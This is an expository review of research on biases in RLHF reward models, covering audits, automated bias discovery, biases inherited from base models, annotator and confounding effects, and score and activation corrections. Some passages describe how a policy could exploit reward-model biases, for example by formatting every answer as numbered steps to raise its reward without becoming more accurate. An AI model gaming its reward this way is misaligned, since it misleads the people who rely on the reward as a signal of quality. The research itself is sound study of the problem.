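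Most of Fein and colleagues' tests use correctness as the standard. Bharadwaj and colleagues used human judgments instead, so they could test attributes that have no right answer. They studied length, list-like structure, jargon, sycophancy and vagueness, with 100 pairs of responses for each. Three people judged every pair. Crowdworkers judged the pairs for four of the attributes. The vagueness questions were about language technology research, so the researchers judged those pairs themselves, presumably knowing which result they expected.

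All four reward models were trained on the same dataset of about 80,000 comparisons, an earlier release than the one used to train the Skywork models in the other audit. On average, they favoured the version with more of the attribute in over 60% of pairs, but the rate varied widely by attribute. They chose the more structured version 89.5% of the time, the longer one 60.1% and the one with more jargon 47.5%.

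People liked length and jargon much less than the models did, choosing the longer version in 33.7% of pairs and the jargon version in 20.9%. With about 100 pairs, these percentages have a margin of error of up to ten points, which is too small to explain the difference. The models and people had about the same preference for structure.

Bharadwaj and colleagues also report miscalibration, the share of pairs on which a reward model disagrees with the majority of the three judges. It averaged 39.4% and exceeded 50% for jargon and vagueness. A reward model that picked the jargon version at random 47.5% of the time would disagree with people on about 49% of pairs, so the real models did no better than chance at predicting when people would accept jargon.

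On sycophancy, the reward models chose the more agreeable version slightly less often than people did, but they disagreed with people on 40.6% of the individual pairs. Both measures are needed because the overall rates can be similar even when models and people often choose differently.

Part of this disagreement comes from the judges. The paper scores agreement among the three judges as 1 for a unanimous verdict and two thirds for a split one. For length, the average score was 71.9%, which implies that only about 16% of the verdicts were unanimous, compared with the 25% expected if the judges had voted at random. The majority verdict on any single length pair is therefore very unreliable, and even an excellent reward model would often disagree with it. The overall share of votes for longer answers is more reliable, because random errors partly cancel out across pairs.

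One audit finds that recent reward models penalize longer answers, and the other finds that older models prefer them. The audits also used different tasks, which may help explain the disagreement. Padding adds little to the solution of a school problem, while a longer answer to an open question from a chat site may contain something useful. The sycophancy results differ for a similar reason. Bharadwaj and colleagues tested a warmer, more validating tone, whereas Fein and colleagues tested whether a reward model would accept a false answer.

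### Mirroring annotators or exaggerating them

Bharadwaj and colleagues calculated how strongly preferences on the edited pairs correlate with the amount of each attribute. The average correlation was −0.12 for people's choices and +0.36 for the reward models'. The researchers suggest that reward models turn small imbalances in the training data into much stronger preferences.

The training data contains such imbalances. In a sample of 2,500 comparisons, annotators chose the response with a list-like structure 65.5% of the time when only one response had it. They chose the response with jargon 54.4% of the time when only one contained it.

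A high skew rate does not by itself prove that a reward model exaggerates its annotators' preferences. A model could learn exactly the preference for jargon in those votes and still have a skew rate of 100%. Under the Bradley-Terry model, a vote share of 54.4% corresponds to a reward bonus of about 0.18, which is enough to make the jargon version score higher every time if the two responses are otherwise identical.

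People who saw the edited pairs chose the structured version about as often as the models did, so the models' 89.5% skew toward structure may not exaggerate human preference, even though it is well above the 65.5% in the training data. In ordinary comparisons, the structured answer is sometimes worse in other ways, which lowers its share of the votes. Editing removes those differences and makes the preference for structure more visible.

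Jargon needs a different explanation. The training labels slightly favoured it, the judges in the audit rejected it about four times out of five, and the reward models showed almost no preference either way. One likely reason the labels and the judges disagreed is that technical vocabulary in ordinary responses often comes with expert content, which annotators reward, whereas the audit added the vocabulary and kept the content roughly fixed. The reward models apparently did not learn to separate the vocabulary from the content.

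The gap between −0.12 and +0.36 therefore combines several effects, and because the signs are opposite, the models can't simply be exaggerating the judges' tastes. The models' preferences on length and jargon differ from people's on the same pairs, and human votes can expose that error. Models and people largely agree on structure, so any bias towards lists would be shared, and this comparison could not reveal it.

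Replacing the human judges with language models could add a strong bias toward sycophancy to the training data, and different models may share it. Bharadwaj and colleagues gave the same pairs to GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which chose the sycophantic version about 75% to 85% of the time, compared with about 50% for people.

### Searching for biases nobody has named

Both audits began with a list of suspected biases, so they could not have found a bias that was not on it. *RewardExplainer* (He, Wu and colleagues, 2026) tries to produce the list automatically. It trains a language model, the explainer, to read two responses that a reward model has scored and describe specific behaviours that might account for the difference in scores, such as restating the question before answering it.

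A second language model then tests each description by adding the behaviour to the lower-scoring response, which should raise its score, and removing it from the higher-scoring response, which should lower its score. Descriptions that pass both tests become preferred examples for DPO training, and those that fail become dispreferred ones. This trains the explainer to propose behaviours that affect the reward.

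In one example, the reward model RM-Mistral-7B scored two wrong answers to the equation 2v − 24 + 26 = 0, whose solution is v = −1. It gave 4.81 to a worked solution ending in v = 24 and 2.39 to a bare answer of v = 4. The explainer proposed that the model was rewarding step-by-step explanation, and edits to both answers supported this. Adding steps to the bare answer raised its score by 1.31, and removing them from the worked solution lowered its score by 3.59.

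Across three reward models, 38% to 48% of the trained explainers' descriptions passed both tests. GPT-4o's descriptions passed 35% to 38% of the time, and those from an older method that chooses from a fixed list of attributes passed 19% to 23% of the time. The tests are fairly lenient because a score only has to move in the right direction, by any amount. If each edit were equally likely to raise or lower the score, a quarter of descriptions would pass both tests by chance.

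To find biases, He and colleagues applied the explainer to 50 pairs scored by RM-Mistral-7B. They kept a description only if it passed both tests and the reward model had disagreed with the human label on that pair. GPT-5.5 then merged the results into six biases:

- padding an answer with repetition
- polished or prestigious wording
- repeating the user's own details back to them
- mentioning related topics that the user did not ask about
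- forceful, decisive wording
- adding precise ranges of uncertainty

Fein and colleagues found that reward models penalise a plain admission of doubt, but RM-Mistral-7B apparently rewards doubt when it is expressed as a number. Adding "80–90% confidence" to an estimate of "around 70% accuracy" can make an answer seem more careful, even with no evidence for the added figure.

The search was only partly open-ended. The instructions for generating the explainer's first training examples already list unnecessary length, prestige language and confidence as possible shortcuts, and some of the training pairs came from the audit by Bharadwaj et al. The findings that depend least on these hints are the repetition of the user's details, the added topics and the numerical uncertainty. He et al. do not report how common each of the six shortcuts is, and 50 pairs would be too few to estimate this well.

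Requiring disagreement with the human label also makes the method worse at finding biases the reward model shares with its annotators than errors it adds. If both favour padded answers, they will usually agree on the pairs where padding decides the outcome, and the filter will discard those pairs.

Other researchers have automated the search for biases in different ways. *BiasScope* (2026) looks for them in language models that act as judges. It alters responses using known biases, collects the judge's explanations of its mistakes and has another language model look for new biases in those explanations. Ordinary reward models don't produce explanations. In a February 2026 method by Wang, Arcuschin and Conmy, which He and colleagues describe, language models repeatedly propose and test hypotheses about a reward model's biases. Liu and colleagues search a reward model's hidden state for the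 attributes it is sensitive to, as a first step towards correcting the model.

### Whether the edits change only one thing

He and colleagues checked their edits on 50 pairs. Two language models rated how well each edit introduced or removed the behaviour and left everything else unchanged, and the average rating was above 9 out of 10. One rater was the model that had made the edits, but the other gave similar ratings.

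Even the chosen examples contain extra changes. In one, the editor was supposed to add a question asking which kind of wave the user meant, but it also deleted an irrelevant question about water waves on the moon. The score rose from −4.16 to −1.69, and either change could have caused the increase.

Vagueness is especially hard to isolate, because making a text vaguer changes what it says. Bharadwaj and colleagues give an example where people preferred a specific answer but the reward model scored a vague one higher. The specific answer is in prose, while the vague one is a series of short, labelled points. The same reward models strongly favour structure, so the format may have contributed to the vague answer's higher score.

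In the structure test, the published instruction for the second rewrite should tell GPT-4o to remove the structure, but it tells it to remove agreeable language. The instruction is identical to the one for sycophancy, so this may be a copying error in the appendix. If GPT-4o was given this instruction, the two versions may have differed more in warmth than in structure, and the 89.5% would need another interpretation.

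### From a biased score to its cause and its effects

A score difference does not show where a bias came from. The three Skywork models in Fein and colleagues' audit share a training pipeline and all penalise padding, so their training data might be the cause, but AllenAI's model, which was trained differently, has the largest penalty. Bharadwaj and colleagues found imbalances in the training data that match some of the biases, but they did not test whether a reward model trained without those imbalances would still have the biases. Such experiments are also needed to trace value differences between base models, or the prefix bias that Kumar, He and colleagues (2025) study in *Detecting Prefix Bias in LLM-based Reward Models*.

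A bias's effect on a policy is just as hard to infer from an audit, because the bias can influence selection only if the policy's responses differ in the relevant attribute. Fein and colleagues tested this for length by having a small language model write 64 solutions to each of several hundred mathematics problems. Within each set, the correlation between length and the AllenAI model's reward was only +0.03, even though padding had lowered the same reward model's accuracy by 25 points in the earlier test. The natural solutions probably varied much less in length than the padded ones.

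On open-ended prompts, the three Skywork models slightly favoured the longer of the 64 candidates, with correlations between length and score of 0.07 to 0.13, even though they penalised padded mathematics solutions. A developer who wants to predict what best-of-N will select therefore has to test the reward model on the policy's own responses to the prompts that matter. Prediction is harder for reinforcement learning because the policy changes during training. A style that is rare at the start can become common if the reward model scores it highly, and an audit of the starting policy's responses could easily miss it.

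## Experiments that trace where the bias comes from

To find the source of a bias, researchers can train several reward models that differ in only one ingredient. If two reward models learn from the same comparisons with the same settings but start from different base models, a lasting difference in their scores must come from the base models. If only the data differ, the difference in scores comes from the data. Annotators are harder to swap, so some experiments simulate them.

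### One-word answers

In 2025, Brian Christian and four co-authors introduced exhaustive token search in *Reward Model Interpretability via Optimal and Pessimal Tokens*. Tokens are the words and word fragments that a language model reads and writes, and each model has a fixed list of them. The method ranks every token on the list by the score a reward model gives it as an answer to a question such as "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" Christian and his co-authors applied it to ten reward models, all built on Meta's Llama or Google's Gemma. Whether a model was built on Llama or Gemma accounted for over a quarter of the variation among the rankings. One developer had trained a reward model on each, using the same preference data. The Gemma-based model gave its highest scores to variants of "Love" and the Llama-based one to variants of "Freedom".

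In a follow-up, *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining*, Christian, Thompson and colleagues tested ten leading reward models, four built on Gemma and six on Llama, with 54 versions of the question. Half asked for the best thing and half for the worst. To save computation, they scored only nouns from a dictionary compiled by psychologists, instead of every token. The dictionary sorts words into agency, which concerns individual goals ("success", "ability"), and communion, which concerns relationships ("love", "friends").

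On questions about the best thing, the Llama-based models ranked agency words higher than the Gemma-based models did, and the Gemma-based models ranked communion words higher. On questions about the worst thing, the pattern reversed, so the words' scores depended on the question. The difference was medium-sized, about 0.4 standard deviations.

The Llama-based models lean towards agency only relative to the Gemma-based models. In a search of the full vocabulary, the ten highest-scoring tokens included an average of 3.67 communion words and 2.33 agency words for the Llama-based models, compared with 5 and 0 for the Gemma-based models.

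A second dictionary, of moral terms, gave a less clear result. Gemma-based models ranked words for loyalty and sanctity higher than Llama-based models did, for questions about both the best thing and the worst thing. This may reflect how familiar the words are to each model more than a difference in values.

### The same split before reward training

The ten released models also differ in size and training data, so comparing them can't isolate the effect of the base model. Christian and colleagues therefore looked at two base models directly, Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.2 3B, and recorded the probability that each assigned to 82 nouns as answers. They found the same split between agency and communion in both the versions trained to follow instructions and the versions trained only to predict text.

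They also compared the two families across the whole vocabulary. The best policy under a reward multiplies the starting model's probabilities by e^(r/β), so any two language models imply a reward that would turn one into the other. This implied reward is proportional to the logarithm of the ratio of their probabilities. Very rare tokens can have huge ratios, so Christian and colleagues weighted each token by its average probability:

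score = ½ (p + q) × (log q − log p)

where p is the token's probability under Gemma and q its probability under Llama. A word whose probability rises from 0.1 to 0.5 scores 0.48. A stray fragment that rises from one in a trillion to one in a billion scores almost nothing, although its ratio is 200 times larger.

"Freedom" had the highest score of the 85,517 shared tokens, and "Love" had the second lowest, just above a formatting mark. Christian and colleagues repeated the comparison for 21 pairings of Gemma and Llama models with up to 70 billion parameters. "Freedom" outscored "Love" in all of them, and the gap generally grew with model size.

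### Training on identical data

In the most direct test, Christian and colleagues trained reward models from Llama 3.2 3B and Gemma 2 2B with the same data, loss and settings. They saved a copy of each model every 1,000 steps and ranked the full vocabulary with each copy. When the models were trained on about 77,000 comparisons from the Skywork dataset, the gap between them was widest at the start, narrowed over the first four saved copies and then stayed roughly constant, including during a second pass through the data.

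Training on the preference data narrowed the gap between the two models but did not close it. The Gemma-based model's scores rose for agency words such as "choice" and fell for communion words such as "neighbors". The Llama-based model's scores rose for "families" and fell for "accuracy".

Christian and colleagues then varied the amount of data, using between 13,000 and 106,000 comparisons from another collection. The gap between Llama and Gemma shrank as the data grew, and it took roughly 100,000 comparisons to mitigate it. A third base model, Qwen2.5-3B, leaned towards communion even more strongly than Gemma. Its gap did not narrow during training on the Skywork data and remained after training on the largest dataset.

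The figure of 100,000 is therefore specific to one pair of base models and one pair of values. Some released reward models still show a large gap after training on more than 630,000 comparisons, but their training method is designed to preserve the base model's ability to generate text and may also preserve its biases.

The training runs used only small models, and the curves that track the gap come from a single question. One-word answers also don't show whether a reward model that scores "Freedom" above "Love" would favour a page of advice that stresses independence. The 2025 study searched for high-scoring answers of up to nine tokens and found similar patterns, but ordinary responses are much longer.

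These experiments show that the scores depend on something other than the annotators' preferences. They can't show which reward model is closer to what people want, because neither word is the correct answer.

### When the preference data decide

Kumar and colleagues studied a different attribute and found that the data mattered more. They added a short statement of identity, such as "I am a woman.", to the start of a response. Their reward models compare two responses and select the one predicted to be better, so the researchers could pair a response with itself and change only the opening. An unbiased model would select each opening half the time.

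Kumar and colleagues trained seven base models on comparisons from Reddit's legal advice forum, treating the reply with more upvotes as the preferred one. The reward model built on Llama 2 7B chose a reply that opened with "I am a woman." over the same reply without an opening 98.8% of the time, and over one that opened with "I am a man." 90.5% of the time. When they added "I am a woman." to the worse of two different replies, the model's accuracy fell by 18 points, from 79%.

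To measure the base models' preferences before this training, the researchers asked each model which of two responses was better and compared the probabilities it assigned to "1" and "2" as the next token. The preferences differed between models. For example, Flan-T5-Large favoured "I am white." over "I am hispanic.", while Falcon-7B favoured the reverse. After training on Reddit data, the reward models generally favoured the openings "I am a woman." and "I am black."

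Some of the initial variety may come from how each base model handles the question format, since the models were tested differently before and after training. Changing the dataset gives better evidence. When Kumar and colleagues trained the same base models on Anthropic's comparisons of machine-written responses, the reward models favoured having no opening and tended to score "I am white." above "I am black." Because the base models were the same, the difference in direction must come from the data.

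The two sets of results are compatible if preference data override the base model only on attributes that the comparisons test. Suppose a reward model's score is a sum of attributes, each multiplied by a weight. Under the Bradley-Terry loss, each comparison then changes an attribute's weight by

learning rate × (1 − predicted probability of the chosen response) × (amount in chosen − amount in rejected)

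The last factor is zero when both responses have the same amount of the attribute. Replies on an advice forum probably often differ in how much people say about themselves, so thousands of comparisons push every base model's weight in the same direction, and its starting value soon stops mattering. Few comparisons pair an answer about love with one about freedom, so that weight keeps much of its starting value. Neither team tested this explanation, and a real network is not a simple sum. But it would explain why a forum dataset on the order of 10,000 examples was enough to align seven base models, while 77,000 comparisons did not close the gap between two.

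Kumar and colleagues show that the reward models converge on the direction of a preference, while Christian and colleagues measure its size. On the legal advice data, the average strength of the gender preference still ranged from 0.36 to 0.48 across the seven base models, out of a maximum of 0.5. The base model may therefore affect how strong a bias is even when the data determine its direction.

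Kumar and colleagues did not identify which comparisons led the models to favour these openings. Reddit voters may have liked such statements, or the statements may have happened to appear in replies that were better for other reasons.

### Annotators with a planted bias

Nobody knows the biases of real annotators, so Ferrara and colleagues built a dataset with simulated ones. They took 7,177 pairs of responses from an existing collection and signed most of them with names from published studies of discrimination. Sixty simulated annotators voted on the pairs. Each had one bias towards names associated with women and another towards names associated with Black people, and both biases averaged about 1.0 on the reward scale. When two responses differed only in whether the name was a woman's, the response with the woman's name won about 72% of the votes.

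They then trained language models on these votes with DPO. In the smaller of their two main models, with 0.5 billion parameters, DPO raised the probability of signing with a woman's name from 0.50 to 0.96, and with a name associated with Black people from 0.52 to 0.99. These final probabilities were well above the share of votes that favoured such names, so DPO had amplified the annotators' preference.

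BA-DPO uses bias terms to account for that preference in the votes. It removed 81% to 95% of the shift across the two attributes and two models. Scores from a separate reward model, computed after removing the signatures from the responses, showed no loss of quality.

Modelling each annotator separately improved the policy only slightly over using a single bias term shared by all sixty, as the theory predicts. A competing method, Group-DRO, gives more weight to groups of annotators whose votes the policy fits badly. It removed only 4% to 18% of the shift, because comparing groups misses a bias they all share.

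The correction depends on declaring the right attributes. When Ferrara and colleagues declared only gender, the model still signed with a name associated with Black people 99% of the time, and the method removed just 28% of the gender shift.

This experiment shows that a shared bias in the votes is enough to produce a biased policy, because the starting model was balanced and the researchers added the bias to the votes. The test favours the correction, though, because the simulated votes follow the formula that BA-DPO assumes, and real people's votes may not.

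### Real annotators and longer answers

Ferrara and colleagues also tested the method on the real votes in MultiPref. When one response had at least 1.5 times as many words as the other, the longer one won 73% of the votes. DPO made the smaller model's answers 96 tokens longer on average and an 8-billion-parameter model's answers 68 tokens longer. BA-DPO removed about half of this increase for both models.

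Some of the longer answers may have been better, so the researchers checked for overcorrection by comparing how well each policy's implied reward predicted votes on pairs that differed in length and on pairs that did not. DPO predicted votes 9 to 13 percentage points better when length differed, which suggests that it had learned the annotators' taste for length. BA-DPO reduced this gap to between 0 and 5 points. R-DPO, a dedicated length penalty, removed 77% to 89% of the extra tokens, but it predicted votes worse when length differed, which Ferrara and colleagues interpret as a reversed bias.

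A preference in the votes does not always visibly affect the policy. Annotators favoured Markdown formatting about as strongly as length, but DPO raised the share of formatted answers by only 3.5 percentage points in the smaller model, which is within the variation between training runs.

Other work also finds that people reward attributes they were not asked to judge. *Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards* (2026) cites studies in which people judged assertive responses to be more factual than they were and preferred responses that agreed with the user. In *HelpSteer3-Preference* (2025), annotators' written reasons for their choices show that length is often a conscious consideration. About 31% contained a word related to length or detail, compared with 49% for correctness. The count includes both "concise" and "thorough", so it does not show whether annotators preferred longer or shorter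 responses.

### Changes in the annotators' judgment

The same person can also choose differently on another day. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), ten people repeated some of their judgments after three days without seeing their earlier choices. They preferred the same response in 68% of 75 comparisons. *Same Words, Different Judgments* (2026) measured reliability between people on a scale where 1 means differences in ratings come entirely from the items being rated. A single person's ratings of text scored 0.24, and the average of about nine people's ratings scored 0.74.

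Averaging would not remove a shift that working conditions caused in all annotators at once. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk) suggests such a shift, in which annotators under sustained distress may come to prefer responses that offer immediate and unconditional validation. If 20% of votes came from annotators in this state, and it made them 15 percentage points more likely to choose such a response, the response's overall vote share would rise by 3 points. If the two responses were otherwise equal, this would raise the validating response's reward by about 0.12 relative to the other.

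These numbers are illustrations, not measurements. The evidence of distress comes mainly from content moderation, and Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk acknowledge that direct evidence from people who compare responses is limited. *Same Words, Different Judgments* found that longer rating sessions did not reduce data quality, which is some evidence against a fatigue effect. But ratings could stay consistent while everyone's preferences shifted together. A proper test would require records of what each annotator had seen and when, which companies rarely release.

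### Features that accompany good answers

A reward model can learn a bias even if no annotator has one. Suppose annotators judge 100 pairs of answers and always choose the correct one, whatever its format:

| Number of pairs | Correct answer | Wrong answer | Annotators choose |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60 | numbered steps | plain prose | numbered steps |
| 15 | plain prose | numbered steps | plain prose |
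| 25 | same format as the wrong answer | same format as the correct answer | the correct answer |

The answer with numbered steps wins in 60 (80%) of the 75 pairs where the format differs. If a reward model could identify correct answers perfectly, using this pattern would not improve its predictions. Suppose instead that its estimate of correctness picks the right answer only 70% of the time, regardless of format. The best fit to the votes then adds 0.85 to the score of the answer that seems correct and 1.39 to the score of the answer with numbered steps. When the two signals conflict, the numbered answer scores higher, and the model predicts that people will prefer it with probability 0.63.

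The bonus is reasonable as a prediction because numbered steps are a sign of a correct answer in these data. It becomes a problem when that association no longer holds, as when a policy learns to put every answer into numbered steps and gains 1.39 in reward without becoming more accurate.

Statisticians call this confounding. *Factored Causal Representation Learning for Robust Reward Modeling in RLHF* (2026) describes it by dividing the contents of a response into factors that cause the true reward and factors, such as length, that only help predict it. Confounding can also come from how developers collect data. *Preference Learning for AI Alignment* (2025) notes that the person who types a question commonly also picks the better answer. The kind of question may then be related to what that person wants from an answer.

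*Aligning LLMs with Domain Invariant Reward Models* (2025) shows the effect with correct labels. The task was to pick the odd one out of five foods. Some reward models were trained only on examples in which four of the foods came from one particular group. If that group was fruit, the right answer was always the food that was not a fruit. On other food groups, these models' accuracy often fell to about 20%, the rate for random guessing. They had apparently learned to avoid the training group instead of finding the odd one out.

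*The Devil Is in the Details* (2025) examined three datasets of responses to images and found that the preferred response was the longer one in 31.5% of pairs in the first, 59.8% in the second and 67.8% in the third. A reward model could easily learn to penalise length from the first dataset and to reward it from the third. Differences like these could help explain why audits find that some reward models favour long answers and others penalise them.

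In real data, confounding is hard to separate from a bias that annotators share, since both make responses with the attribute win more often. *Selective Tie Learning* (2026) describes another 2026 analysis that treats them as two distinct causes of a reward model's reliance on irrelevant features. As a remedy, *Selective Tie Learning* proposes training on selected pairs labelled as ties. In the example above, a tie between two correct answers, one numbered and one in prose, would train the model to give the format no weight.

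Kumar and colleagues used a similar idea to reduce the effect of identity statements. They made three copies of each training example, added randomly chosen openings to the responses and kept the original labels, so the openings carried no information about which response was better. The retrained model's accuracy depended much less on the openings, with little loss of overall accuracy. Training on statements about race also partly reduced the effect of statements about gender, and vice versa.

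### Which sources a correction could reach

Collecting more preference data can weaken a bias that comes from the base model if the comparisons involve the biased attribute. It does not remove a bias that annotators share, and it can reinforce confounding. In the robot tasks of *Causally Robust Reward Learning from Reason-Augmented Preference Feedback* (2026), standard reward models improved only marginally as the number of comparisons grew from 200 to 2,000, because the extra data contained the same misleading feature.

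Adjusting the score for a declared attribute can correct a bias whatever its source. Ferrara and colleagues showed this with the policies that DPO had taught to favour certain names. They trained each policy further on pairs of its own answers that differed only in the name, with a fixed offset against the favoured names and no new votes. The average probability of a woman's name fell from 0.96 to 0.50, and quality scores barely changed. Their first calculated offset had lowered it only to 0.74, so they had to adjust the offset using measured results. They note that reweighting the names when the model generates an answer would have the same target. This approach needs a known target, which exists for names but not for the balance between agency and communion.

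Editing activations could reduce a bias inherited from the base model if researchers can find that bias in the hidden state. Christian and colleagues did not try to remove the split, but they saw it in the base models' probabilities, so the hidden states probably contain some trace of it. If the bias comes from confounding, an edit can remove the bonus for numbered steps but can't make the model better at judging correctness. In the example, removing the bonus would lower accuracy on similar pairs from 77.5% to 70%, so the accuracy limit in *BiasReducer* could rule out the edit.

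An ensemble built on several base models might average out their different preferences about love and freedom. It would not remove the preference for "I am a woman." in reward models trained on Reddit data, because all the base models learned it. A distributional reward model could show where annotators disagree, as they did in the planted dataset about race-associated names, on which one of the three groups had the opposite preference. It would be much less useful for detecting the bias toward gender-associated names, because all three groups favoured them.

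Reasoning before judging could help most with confounding. If working through an answer raised the reward model's accuracy on correctness from 70% to 95%, the correctness signal would have a log-odds weight of 2.94 and would outweigh the 1.39 for numbered steps. Reasoning offers no comparable check on whether freedom matters more than love, and the reward model would still rely on its base model to decide.

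## Benchmark tests of corrections to scores and activations

The simplest inference-time correction, the length penalty, changes nothing inside the reward model:

corrected reward = r − α × (number of characters)

Huang, Qiu and colleagues (2024), in *Post-hoc Reward Calibration*, tested the penalty at α = 0.001, the same rate as Shinoda and colleagues. The effect of a fixed penalty depends on how widely a reward model's scores are spread. It reverses many rankings of answers if the scores for a prompt usually lie within 1 point of each other, but few if they usually lie within 20. Huang and colleagues saw this when they used eight reward models to rank 184 language models by scoring their answers. The penalty improved most of the rankings, but it did not help one reward model and made another's ranking worse.

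The right penalty also depends on how much the responses differ in length. In RewardBench, a benchmark of response pairs with a known better response, 60% of pairs differ by less than 600 characters. In the ranking test, fewer than 40% of pairs were that close, so the same α had a larger effect. A penalty also pushes every reward model towards shorter answers, which is harmful if the model already favours them, as four of the five that Fein and colleagues audited did on mathematics.

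### Estimating the length bias from the scores

Huang and colleagues proposed a method that estimates the size of the bias instead of fixing it in advance. They assume that a reward is the sum of two parts:

r(x) = r\*(x) + b(length of x)

Here r\* is the reward without the bias, and b depends only on length. One way to estimate b at 500 characters is to average the scores of all responses with about 500 characters. It is hard to decide how wide that range should be, because a narrow range contains few responses and a wide one mixes lengths with different biases. Locally weighted regression makes the choice less important. It fits a straight line to the scores of responses of similar length, gives the closest ones the most weight, and takes the line's value at the length in question. Doing this at every length produces a smooth curve, m, and the correction subtracts the rise in the curve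 from the difference in scores:

corrected difference = r(A) − r(B) − [m(length of A) − m(length of B)]

Suppose the curve is at 1.0 for 500 characters and 2.5 for 2,000, and a wrong answer of 2,000 characters scores 0.5 higher than a correct one of 500. The correction lowers the long answer's score by 1.5 relative to the short one's, so the correct answer then scores 1.0 higher.

The method needs no preference labels. Instead, Huang and colleagues make the strong assumption that answers of any two lengths are equally good on average. If the 2,000-character answers are in fact better by 0.6 on average, subtracting the full 1.5 overcorrects by 0.6. The method also needs many responses at each length and a bias that changes gradually with length.

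Huang and colleagues tested the method on 33 reward models using RewardBench. Combining the regression with a length penalty raised accuracy by an average of 3.11 points, and no model lost more than about 1 point. The regression alone lowered accuracy for five of the models. The average strength of the correlation between length and reward fell from 0.29 to 0.02, compared with 0.21 for the length penalty. The 0.02 figure is weaker evidence than it looks because they measured the correlation on the same responses they used to fit the curve.

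In a more demanding test, language models answered the same instructions three times: normally, in as much detail as possible, and as concisely as possible. A good judge should give a language model a similar win rate each time. For the eight reward models in the ranking test, a measure of how much the win rate varied ranged from 9.0% to 11.8% after the regression, and from 12.1% to 37.8% after the length penalty.

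The same regression works for anything a program can count. When Huang and colleagues applied it to Markdown features such as lists, accuracy on RewardBench rose by an average of 1.86 points.

### Where style helps and where it misleads

A correction can raise a reward model's average accuracy while lowering its accuracy on some kinds of comparison. RM-Bench, another benchmark for reward models, can show this because it includes each correct and each incorrect response in several styles, from plain to elaborate. On its easy split, the correct response has the more elaborate style, so a bias toward elaborate style helps the reward model choose correctly. Both responses have the same style on the normal split, and the incorrect response has the more elaborate style on the hard split.

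Shinoda and colleagues tested the length penalty and the regression on RM-Bench with two reward models, FsfairX and the smaller GRM.

| Reward model | Correction | Easy | Normal | Hard | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FsfairX | none | 88.4% | 75.7% | 49.8% | 71.3% |
| FsfairX | length penalty | 82.4% | 77.1% | 59.6% | 73.0% |
| FsfairX | regression | 59.6% | 74.1% | 80.1% | 71.3% |
| GRM | none | 86.7% | 71.5% | 45.7% | 68.0% |
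| GRM | length penalty | 84.0% | 71.6% | 51.3% | 68.9% |
| GRM | regression | 69.5% | 70.2% | 67.0% | 68.9% |

A correction that removed only the effect of style should move accuracy on the easy and hard splits to about the level of the normal split, where style can't influence the choice. Some loss of accuracy on the easy split is therefore a sign of success. For FsfairX, such a correction would bring all three splits to about 75.7% and raise overall accuracy by more than 4 points.

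The regression went well past that target for FsfairX. The corrected model is much more accurate when the correct response is plain than when it is elaborate, so it now prefers plain responses. It gained 30 points on the hard split and lost 29 on the easy split, which leaves the overall score the same as before even though the bias has reversed. The much cruder length penalty did better overall because it shifted the model's preference only about half as far.

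The regression came close to the ideal result with GRM. The three accuracies were within about 3 points of each other, and accuracy on the normal split fell by only 1.3 points.

Pooling prompts, which Fein and colleagues object to, is one possible reason for the different outcomes. If a reward model gives higher scores to every answer on topics that need long answers, the curve rises with length, and subtracting it penalises the longer of two answers to the same prompt for no reason. Shinoda and colleagues did not test this explanation.

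GRM's results also show how much a bias can depend on the test. On RewardBench, GRM was right 89.9% of the time when the better response was longer and 89.3% when it was shorter, so it had almost no visible length bias. The regression widened this gap slightly, to 90.6% and 88.4%. On RM-Bench, GRM was 41 points more accurate on the easy split than on the hard one.

Lamparth and colleagues define a reward model's reliance on an attribute relative to a given set of responses. They find the weighted sum of attributes that best approximates the reward over that set, and the weight on length is the model's reliance on length. This weight can differ between sets, so a correction estimated on one set may be too large or too small for another.

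### Removing a direction from the hidden state

A program can count characters, but it can't easily measure hedging or flattery. Methods that edit activations use the reward model's own internal representation of such attributes. Fein and colleagues start with two sets of responses that differ in one attribute. For length, these are the padded and the ordinary versions of the same correct mathematics solutions. They average the hidden states in each set, subtract one average from the other, and scale the result to length 1. The outcome, p, is the direction in which the hidden state moves when a response gets longer. They then remove that direction from the hidden state of any new response:

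h_new = h − α (p · h) p

The product p · h measures how far h extends in the direction p. With α = 1 the edit removes that component completely.

A hidden state with two numbers, the first for quality and the second for length, illustrates the edit. With reward weights w = (1, 0.5), the model gives one point per unit of quality and half a point per unit of length. A short correct answer at (2, 1) scores 2.5, and a long wrong answer at (1, 4) scores 3.0. If the measured direction is exactly the length axis, p = (0, 1), the edit sets the second number to zero. The scores become 2.0 and 1.0, so the correct answer ranks higher.

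Now suppose that the long responses used to measure the direction were also better than the short ones, by 1.5 units of quality for every 2 units of length. The difference between the averages is (1.5, 2), which scales to p = (0.6, 0.8). Removing this direction from h has the same effect on the score as replacing the weights w with

w − (w · p) p = (1, 0.5) − 1.0 × (0.6, 0.8) = (0.4, −0.3)

The edited reward model gives less than half as much credit for quality as before, and it subtracts points for length.

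| Response | Hidden state | Original score | After removing (0, 1) | After removing (0.6, 0.8) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short, correct | (2, 1) | 2.5 | 2.0 | 0.5 |
| Long, wrong | (1, 4) | 3.0 | 1.0 | −0.8 |
| Long, correct | (2, 4) | 4.0 | 2.0 | −0.4 |
| Short, wrong | (1, 1) | 1.5 | 1.0 | 0.1 |

Both edits fix the first pair. But the second edit also makes the model rank the short wrong answer above the long correct one, a pair the original model ranked correctly. A developer who tested only pairs with a longer wrong answer would find the two edits equally successful.

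This is why it matters that Fein and colleagues compared two versions of the same correct answer. The comparison keeps quality roughly fixed.

### How well the projection works

The direction for length came only from school mathematics problems, but it also worked on the more varied prompts of RewardBench 2. For DeBERTa, the oldest of the five reward models, the rank correlation between reward and length fell from 0.611 to 0.067. For Skywork-Llama-8B, which penalises padding, the correlation rose slightly, from 0.267 to 0.305. Unlike a length penalty, the projection can correct a bias for or against length, because it removes whatever weight the model gave to length.

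The average accuracy of the five models on RewardBench 2 fell from 70.1% to 69.3% after the length edit. Fein and colleagues describe this as no significant loss, based on a statistical test of whether accuracy fell by less than 5 points. They chose 5 points because that is roughly the gap between the first and fifth models on the benchmark's leaderboard. A correction could therefore lower a leading model's accuracy by almost that much and still pass. The measured loss of 0.8 points is more informative than the test result, although an individual model may have lost more than this average.

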